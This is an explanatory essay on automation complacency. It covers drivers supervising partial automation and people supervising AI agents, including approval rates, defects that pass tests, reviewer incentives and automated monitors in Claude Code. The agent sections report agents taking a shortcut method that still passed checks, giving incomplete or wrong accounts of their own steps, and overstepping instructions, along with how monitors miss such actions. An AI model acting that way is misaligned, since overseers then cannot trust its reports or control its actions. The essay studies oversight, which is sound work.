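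At the end, the car in front suddenly changed lanes, revealing either an inflatable car or a bin bag in the road. The drivers had about three seconds to avoid it, though they could have glimpsed it earlier as they came over a crest. Their car neither braked nor warned them. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not affect whether they crashed or how quickly they responded. Some drivers without this requirement crashed before touching the wheel. Nearly all the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, although they had been told it might not. Half an hour of flawless driving evidently influenced their expectations more than the instructions did.

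Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. But the researchers asked about trust after the event, and someone who has just driven into an obstacle may well explain it by saying they trusted the car. The drivers also knew they were on a test track with a safety driver aboard, and may have expected somebody to prevent a collision. Even so, the finding resembles Manzey's fault-diagnosis experiments, in which some students opened the right readings and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. A camera that checks only gaze direction would have classed the drivers who crashed as attentive.

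### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber wanted its cars to drive without supervision, but during development an employee sat behind the wheel and had to watch the road, as the driver of a Level 2 car does.

According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classed her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the system discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross its path. It recognised an emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system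 was driving, because the two could interfere.

The operator had been streaming a television programme on a phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and braked only after the impact.

The charge of complacency is better supported here than in most accident reports, because a camera in the car recorded where the operator was looking and she had no other task that justified looking away. The NTSB listed her failure to watch the road first among the causes. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little about automation complacency. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. Managers could have reviewed the camera footage for phone use, but they rarely did.

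In 2019 prosecutors decided there was no basis for charging Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. That outcome reflects the law's focus on the person at the wheel. It is a poor guide to prevention, because a company that assigns people to watch a dependable machine alone at night can expect some of them to stop watching. A second person, regular checks of the video or working emergency brakes might each have prevented the death.

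### Hands-free Fords and Tesla's supervised system

Ford's BlueCruise system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways while a camera checks that they are facing the road. In preliminary reports in 2024, the NTSB described two crashes early that year in which Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph. The first crash, in San Antonio, killed one person, and the second, in Philadelphia, killed two. Police later charged the Philadelphia driver with causing the deaths while under the influence, so that crash is weak evidence about how sober drivers supervise the system.

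The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, also examined the technology. In January 2025 it reported that Ford's system was designed not to respond to stationary objects detected at long range when the car was going faster than 62 mph, to avoid braking for harmless ones. Ford had made the usual trade-off between misses and false alarms, and relied on drivers to handle the misses, although they might have driven thousands of miles without seeing one.

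In April 2024, NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older system, after reviewing a larger set of cases, 956 crashes in all. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system had apparently played a part. Investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard in 109 crashes. In 59 of these, it was five seconds or more, which is longer than the average takeover time, so slow reflexes cannot explain most of these 59 crashes. Because the sample contains only crashes, it does not show how often drivers noticed a hazard and avoided it.

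Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also handles city streets, but drivers must still watch the road. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into reports that cars using it had run red lights and broken other traffic laws. Tesla said the next month that cars using the system travelled about 5 million miles per major collision, compared with about 700,000 for the average US vehicle. Tesla's figures for the system cover cars with a driver supervising, so they don't show how many collisions the drivers prevented or how safe the car would be if they stopped paying attention.

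### Steering sensors, cameras, warnings and lockouts

*How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (Cabrall, Eriksson and de Winter, 2018) reported that most carmakers judged attention from the steering wheel and that only General Motors used a camera aimed at the driver. Steering sensors are cheap, but they detect whether the driver is holding the wheel rather than whether the driver is paying attention. In the month-long Tesla study, about half of the reminders appeared when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. On the Swedish test track, hands on the wheel did not prevent crashes. In 2017, after a Tesla driver in Florida died in a collision with a lorry, the NTSB called steering torque a poor substitute for measuring attention.

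Cameras are better than steering-wheel sensors because they can detect a driver looking at a phone. On the test track, 70% of those who crashed had looked at the road relatively little during the preceding half hour, so gaze is a useful warning sign. But the reminders kept people's eyes on the road without making them step in. In 2024 Tesla began using its cabin camera instead of the steering wheel to monitor drivers whenever the camera could see their eyes. This removed a nuisance that drivers had learned to work around, but Tesla has not published a controlled comparison of whether they supervise better as a result.

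Drivers in the Tesla study responded to most escalating warnings within seconds, and experiments on takeover suggest that people react faster to sound and vibration than to a visual message. The delay before the strongest warning also matters. In a Tesla of that period, Cabrall and colleagues found that the first beeps came 15 seconds after the initial message and that the system disengaged after 30 seconds. At 70 mph, the car would have travelled more than 900 metres by then. Volvo's system had only one stage of warning, and Infiniti's seemed to have none.

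Lockouts are meant to deter drivers who ignore all the warnings. Of the 16 lockouts in the Tesla study, 12 involved the same driver, so they evidently didn't deter that person. A lockout that ends with the trip may be too mild for such drivers. Tesla has since introduced longer suspensions for repeated inattention. To find out whether these work, researchers would have to compare drivers with and without them, and measure attention as well as the number of warnings.

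Another option is to eliminate the supervising role. Cabrall and colleagues describe an argument by Victoria Banks and colleagues that people should either drive or not drive. Carmakers would then skip from driver assistance to cars that need no supervision. Fewer than 5% of the research papers Cabrall and colleagues surveyed recommended avoiding the role, while about 70% suggested designs that support the driver's understanding. Carmakers could also reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the automation takes over only when a camera detects distraction. Drivers would then stay in practice, though they might become careless if they knew the car would rescue them.

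### Ratings and rules

IIHS published its first ratings of safeguards in partial automation in March 2024. To get a good rating, a system has to monitor both gaze and hands, escalate its warnings quickly, and, if the driver does not respond, slow the car and lock the driver out of the system. Of the 14 systems tested, none was rated good, one, from Lexus, was acceptable, two were marginal, and 11 were poor, including those from Ford and Tesla. IIHS gives higher ratings for features that research supports, but it has not shown that cars with higher ratings crash less.

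European rules have become stricter. In 2017, a driver could take both hands off the wheel for 15 seconds before getting a visual warning and 30 seconds before an audible one, as Pipkorn and colleagues note. A United Nations regulation for partial automation, which took effect in September 2024, requires systems to monitor whether drivers are engaged, including where they look. Since July 2026, all new cars sold in the European Union, with or without partial automation, must also have a distraction warning. Above 50 km/h, the warning must go off once the driver has looked down for about 3.5 seconds.

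A car at 113 km/h covers 110 metres in 3.5 seconds. US guidelines for in-car screens advise that a single glance away from the road last no more than two seconds, but they were written for people driving by hand. Vasta and Biondi doubt that the same limit fits partial automation. If regulators set the limit too low, cars will warn drivers so often that they learn to ignore the warnings, as operators did at the refinery in Ohio.

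The United States has relied more on crash reports, investigations and recalls. In December 2023, after pressure from NHTSA, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars for a software update meant to strengthen Autopilot's attention warnings. NHTSA opened a new inquiry four months later because cars with the update had continued to crash.

### Whether partial automation reduces crashes

There is little evidence so far that partial automation prevents crashes, although a system that keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance could do so even if its driver is less attentive. IIHS said in 2020 that adaptive cruise control might have safety benefits, but neither field tests nor insurance claims showed a similar benefit from adding lane centring. In 2024 its researchers compared Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation, and again found no convincing reduction in crashes. Where crash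 rates were lower, the difference also appeared on slower roads where people seldom use the system, so something else had probably caused it.

Simple comparisons of crashes per mile can mislead because drivers use automation mainly on safer roads. Suppose that people crash once per million miles on motorways and three times per million on other roads. Drivers in general do 30% of their miles on motorways, but those using a certain system do 90% there. If the system had no effect at all, its users would still crash

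0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

times per million miles, compared with 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4 for everyone else. The carmaker could truthfully advertise half as many crashes.

Tesla's supervised system works on most roads, which reduces this problem, but others remain. US vehicles are on average older than Teslas and often lack emergency braking, and drivers may take over from the automation just when a situation becomes dangerous. In Tesla's own figures, the gap is smaller when the supervised system is compared with Teslas driven by hand.

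The evidence for automatic emergency braking is much stronger. It leaves the driving to the person and acts only when a collision is close. IIHS has found that it cuts rear-end crashes by about half when combined with a collision warning. Like the ground proximity warning in aircraft, it adds a check on the person without making them a supervisor. Most cars with partial automation also have emergency braking, so their owners may be safer than average for reasons unrelated to lane centring.

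The cleanest test would give thousands of people the same car and enable lane centring for half of them at random. It would have to be large because the United States has only about one road death per 80 million miles. The volunteers in the Tesla study drove 12,000 miles with the system on. Researchers could count less serious crashes, which are far more common, but they would still need many millions of miles and the carmakers' records of when each driver had the system on.

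## People who supervise AI agents

A driver usually finds out about a car's mistake within seconds. Someone who asks an AI agent to fix a program or analyse data may have hours to check the work, but an error can stay hidden the whole time. Most of the evidence on supervising agents comes from programmers, who adopted them first. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through the public interface of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

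### Approving, watching, steering and auditing

A researcher who asks an agent to remove duplicate records from a database can supervise the agent in several ways. Before it starts, the researcher can *steer* it by defining what counts as a duplicate and giving it access only to a copy of the data. The agent can wait for the researcher to *approve* each deletion. The researcher can also *watch* the agent's log as it works and interrupt if something looks wrong, or *audit* the result afterwards against the original records.

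In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know what the agent can do, see what it is doing and have real control over it. A pause button doesn't help someone who cannot tell when to press it. Passi and Singh think developers have concentrated on buttons and approval prompts partly because these are easier to build than a readable account of the agent's work.

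An approval prompt corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan's scale, where the computer acts if the human agrees. An agent that works alone and reports when it has finished is at level 7. Users often move between the two during a single task.

### How the conditions compare with earlier experiments

Many people who use agents have other work to do, and the agent is consistently reliable on routine tasks. These conditions produced the most missed failures in the 1993 flight simulation. One student in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reported scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. Harmful actions are also rare among the hundreds of harmless ones in a long session, which should make people less ready to report them. However, agents still fail often on hard tasks, and a user's experience with one model may be a poor guide to the next.

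The amount of work to check is new. In early 2026, The Decoder cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. An agent may finish such tasks much sooner, so a supervisor can at once receive work that would take a person hours, without having followed any of it.

The supervisor also often relies on the agent's own report of what it did. Passi and Singh warn that a model's explanation of its steps can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the explanation can indicate that a step is complete when it isn't.

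People who supervise agents have some advantages over drivers and pilots. They can often stop the work without danger, rerun a program or restore an earlier version of a file. These advantages disappear when an agent sends an email, publishes private data or deletes the only copy of something.

### What users approve

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. According to company usage figures from early that year, reported by The Decoder, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used the agent for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes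 wrong.

That could be a sensible way to divide attention, or it could be complacency. We cannot tell which from the figures, because nobody recorded how many interruptions were needed. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's report as reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that some users may also have changed the default setting because they preferred fewer prompts. On Anthropic's public interface, humans had some oversight of 87% of actions in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% in complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks have many more steps, so approving each step is less practical.

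Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to act. Most requests are harmless, so a careful reviewer might approve just as many. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting. They may think harder about plans, which are less frequent and raise questions about what the user wants, though rejecting a plan can also be a matter of taste.

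To find out what people miss, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did after seeing 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic has since made this check the default in place of most approval prompts.

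The testers had no code of their own to protect, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. We also can't be sure that earlier prompts caused the fall from 17% to 5%, because the people who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers. The published comparison also omits how often the testers and the automated check blocked harmless commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since agents that interrupt less are more useful. Even so, 13.6% is so low that a prompt before every command looks like weak protection.

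### Defects that pass the tests

Dissanayake and colleagues studied errors that are harder to see than a dangerous command. Thirty-six people who knew the programming language Python each completed six short tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

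Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%) for which the researchers had a result. In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should then be zero. Rerunning the example in the instructions might not have exposed it.

People did more than run the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 they did only something general, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that revealed the defect, but they failed to recognise the defect in five of these and failed to fix it in four more. Some students in Manzey's experiments made a similar mistake.

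In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed or failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide than confidence to whether they had fixed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of that difference is the time the repair took. Gaze and heart rate did not reliably distinguish the two groups of tasks.

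Participants who knew more about programming fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The success rate also rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier programs performed. They may have learned to check better, become used to the tasks, or realised that the researchers were planting errors.

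Visible failures seemed to have only a brief effect. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. In Manzey's experiment, though, students who had seen an early failure kept checking for the rest of the session.

Everyone in the study worked with the agent, so the study cannot show how many defects people missed because of automation and how many were hard to find anyway. The share of defects that people fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. The agent was also wrong in four of the six tasks, which should have made people more suspicious than a reliable agent would have. But they had little to lose, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve more effort.

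### A correct answer by the wrong method

Checking only an agent's final answer can miss a faulty method. In the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, researchers asked an agent to analyse how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those results, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent initially passed.

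The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. The same method would have given a wrong answer for a less typical fly. In another task, an agent could shift every label by one video frame, because one programming language counts from zero and another from one. The program would run normally and the graph would still look plausible.

Full logs exist for this kind of audit, but they can be very long. Passi and Singh describe five agents that had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents were farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. Reading them all could take longer than looking up the answer, so an auditor needs a quicker test. In the fly laboratory, one researcher plotted the movement of the left and right front legs. The legs should alternate when a fly walks, so if they don't in the plot, something went wrong earlier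 in the analysis.

This account comes from one laboratory whose staff were testing agents, so it cannot show how often such errors occur or how ordinary users would handle them. But it shows why a supervisor needs to know the subject, since someone who had never seen a fly walk would not have known what the graph should look like.

### Accountability for checking

*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments in which 1,370 people imagined doing a service job with AI. In the first, participants reviewed four social media posts for a clothing shop. One post wrongly said that the shop was always open, and another promised free shipping on every order. The researchers told some participants to check everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, and told the others that they only had to do basic checks and that no manager would review the posts.

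People who felt less accountable rated themselves as more complacent, and more complacent people were more likely to accept the two false posts. Each extra point on the seven-point complacency scale raised the odds of accepting the first false post by about 75%. Complacency made no significant difference to whether people accepted the correct posts. An experiment with 160 retail workers gave similar results. In another experiment, about a customer refund, the link between low accountability and complacency was strongest when the task was both complicated and one of several urgent jobs.

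These results are weaker evidence for accountability than they first appear. Le and Kunz based their main analyses on how accountable people said they felt, which loses much of the benefit of assigning them to groups at random. Once the analysis adjusted for complacency, accountability had no significant direct effect on whether people accepted errors. The "low accountability" instructions also asked for less checking, so some participants may have checked less only because they were told to.

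In the last experiment, the link between complacency and a tendency to accept errors was weaker when people were accountable for the outcome than for following the process. This fits Skitka's finding that students made fewer errors when they were accountable for accuracy. A company that records only whether someone clicked "approve" is holding that person accountable for the process.

How managers describe an AI may also affect how people review its work. In a Boston Consulting Group study reported by Fortune (2026), people who thought a named AI "employee" had produced a document found fewer errors in it and felt less accountable than people who reviewed it under other labels. They were also more likely to ask a colleague to review it again.

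### Why better AI makes checking costlier to motivate

Attention is one explanation for why people check reliable machines less. Economists offer another, that checking takes effort and seldom finds an error. As AI makes fewer errors, an employer has to pay more to motivate someone to look for them, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school call the human-AI contracting paradox.

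Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out a general version. In a simple case, an AI is wrong with probability *p*. A reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, catches that share of the AI's errors, and bears a cost of *e*²/2. If the employer pays *R* for each correct final answer, the reviewer's expected gain is

*R*[1 − *p*(1 − *e*)] − *e*²/2.

More effort benefits the reviewer until *e* = *Rp*, so the employer must set *R* at 0.5/*p* to have half of the errors caught. *R* must be 5 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 50 at 1% and 500 at 0.1%, although the effort costs the reviewer only 0.125 each time. Yin and colleagues prove that more complicated payment rules cannot avoid this problem if they depend only on whether answers are correct. The necessary pay may grow more slowly as errors become rarer, but it still grows without limit.

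In the model, reviewers know how often the AI fails and care only about money and effort, and their employer cannot see how hard they try. Real reviewers may also care about their reputation or the people an error would hurt. The model also doesn't allow pay to fall below zero. If the employer could fine a reviewer 0.5/*p* for each error that got through, the average fine would be 0.25 per task however rarely the AI failed. But at an error rate of 0.1%, a single fine would be 500, which few people would accept.

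The paradox matters most when a single error is very damaging, because otherwise the employer can stop checking as errors become rare. Knowledge at Wharton lists an end to checking among the possible responses, along with delaying adoption or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. It also favours AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, since people then know where to look for errors. Lee and See made a similar recommendation, based on their argument for better resolution in trust.

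Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a share ρ of the tasks and paying the reviewer a bonus *b* for each one corrected. In the simple case, the reviewer's effort becomes ρ*b* and no longer depends on how good the AI is. With planted errors in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10, the reviewer again catches half and earns an average bonus of 0.25 per task. This works only if the planted errors look like real ones.

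### Missed actions and agents per person

Suppose an agent attempts one harmful action a day for 20 working days. If its supervisor catches 33% of them, about 13 get through, compared with 10 at 50% and about 4 at 82%. The 33% and 82% rates come from the 1993 flight simulation, and all three rates are illustrations rather than forecasts. Even at 82%, the chance of catching all 20 is about 2%, so the supervisor also needs a way to undo the damage.

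Supervising several agents also takes time. If each runs alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, one person can serve at most

(20 + 4) / 4 = 6

agents. With six, the person is busy every minute, and any delay leaves an agent waiting. If it takes another two minutes to remember what each agent was doing, the maximum drops to four. Agents that run for longer don't necessarily raise the limit, because there is more work to review when they stop. If review always takes a fifth as long as the run, the maximum stays at six.

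Research on remote-controlled aircraft and missiles suggests leaving supervisors a good deal of spare time. In 2007 Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had people redirect simulated missiles in flight, and found that performance fell once they were busy more than about 70% of the time. In the example, four agents would keep a supervisor busy 67% of the time and five would take 83%, so this limit allows four. Cummings and Paul Mitchell calculated in 2008 that allowing for delays, including the time operators take to notice that a drone needs them, cut the number of drones one person could control by up to 67%. A cut that large would reduce six agents to two. Controlling drones and missiles is quite different from reviewing code or documents, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

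Supervising many tools may also be tiring. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers, in which those who did a high degree of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue. Productivity seemed to decline once people used four or more AI tools at once. The survey cannot show that oversight caused the fatigue, since people with demanding jobs may also use more AI.

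### Reviewing by risk

A person who cannot check everything should start with the actions that would do the most harm. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful, a supervisor who clicks through them all and catches 14% of the harmful ones stops one or two. If a filter picks out 50 actions, including eight of the harmful ones, a supervisor who catches half of those eight stops four. Harmful actions also make up 16% of what the supervisor sees instead of 1%, which should make the supervisor more willing to say "no".

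No one reviews the two harmful actions that the filter misses, so the filter's quality matters more than the supervisor's. Filters can easily recognise a command that deletes files or sends data outside the company, but they are less likely to flag the analysis that used one fly. Supervisors should therefore also check a random sample of the work that the filter does not flag.

### Planting known errors

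Airports test screeners by inserting artificial threats into baggage scans, and companies could test the people who review AI output in the same way. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* includes this among several untested proposals for banks. Yin and colleagues suggest either adding errors to the AI's output or reusing real mistakes that people corrected earlier. Old mistakes are more realistic, but a company needs to have saved enough of them. Either way, it has to remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before anyone uses the work.

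Measuring detection takes many errors. If reviewers catch 50 of 100, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.10,

so the true rate is probably between 40% and 60%. A reviewer who saw one planted error each working day would need about five months to reach 100. The method is therefore better for comparing teams or procedures than for judging one person. The result also applies only to the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, and reviewers may do worse on mistakes that nobody has anticipated. Managers should count how often reviewers reject correct work too, because the easiest way to catch every planted error is to reject everything. With AI advice in medicine, such rejections can do more harm than the errors they prevent.

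### Rotation and manual practice

American Banker's list also includes rotating reviews among teams and appointing an "AI skeptic" each week. A fresh reviewer might notice problems that a tired one has come to ignore. But in Dissanayake's study, knowledge of programming helped people find defects, so rotation could make reviews worse if the new reviewers know less about the work.

Rotating tasks between the person and the AI has better support, since ten minutes of manual control improved monitoring in Parasuraman's experiments. How much practice people need to keep their skills is uncertain. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model in which people must work on a share

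*h* = γ / (φπ + γ)

of cases themselves. Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from dealing with its failures, and γ is how fast their skill fades. If learning is ten times as fast as fading, people have to work on half the cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and on 91% when it fails 1% of the time. A better AI would then save very little labour.

That conclusion assumes that people learn only from cases the AI gets wrong. In an extended version of the model, they can also learn from cases the AI gets right. If they learn half as much from a correct case as from a failure, the share needed at a 1% failure rate falls from 91% to about 17%. The model can show what researchers would have to measure, but it is not a sound basis for a staffing rule.

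### Automated monitors

The automated check in Claude Code was far better than the testers at spotting dangerous commands, and adding the testers would have helped very little. They refused only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked, which suggests that some commands were hard for both to spot.

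Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the sessions. Users had chosen which mode to work in, so differences in their tasks could explain part of the gap.

The check still misses some actions it should block. An earlier version let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. With so few cases, the true rate could be roughly 10% to 30%. A monitor may also make the same mistakes as the agent if both use similar models, much as the two position estimates on the Royal Majesty relied on the same compass. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

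Monitors change what people have to do. Claude Code returns to manual approval if its monitor blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then the user may have spent hours on something else and will need time to understand what the agent was trying to do. But a request that follows several blocked actions gives the user more reason to pay attention than the hundredth routine prompt.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

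The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, as In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants or assess credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

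The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. An AI agent falls under Article 14 only if its use counts as high-risk, and ordinary programming usually doesn't.

Hallsworth objects that the Act does not say whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation they need. This overstates the problem with skills, because Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The objection is stronger for attention, because reminders to verify did not help Skitka's students, so making people aware of automation bias may not change what they do. Neither article requires an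 organisation to measure how many errors its overseers catch.
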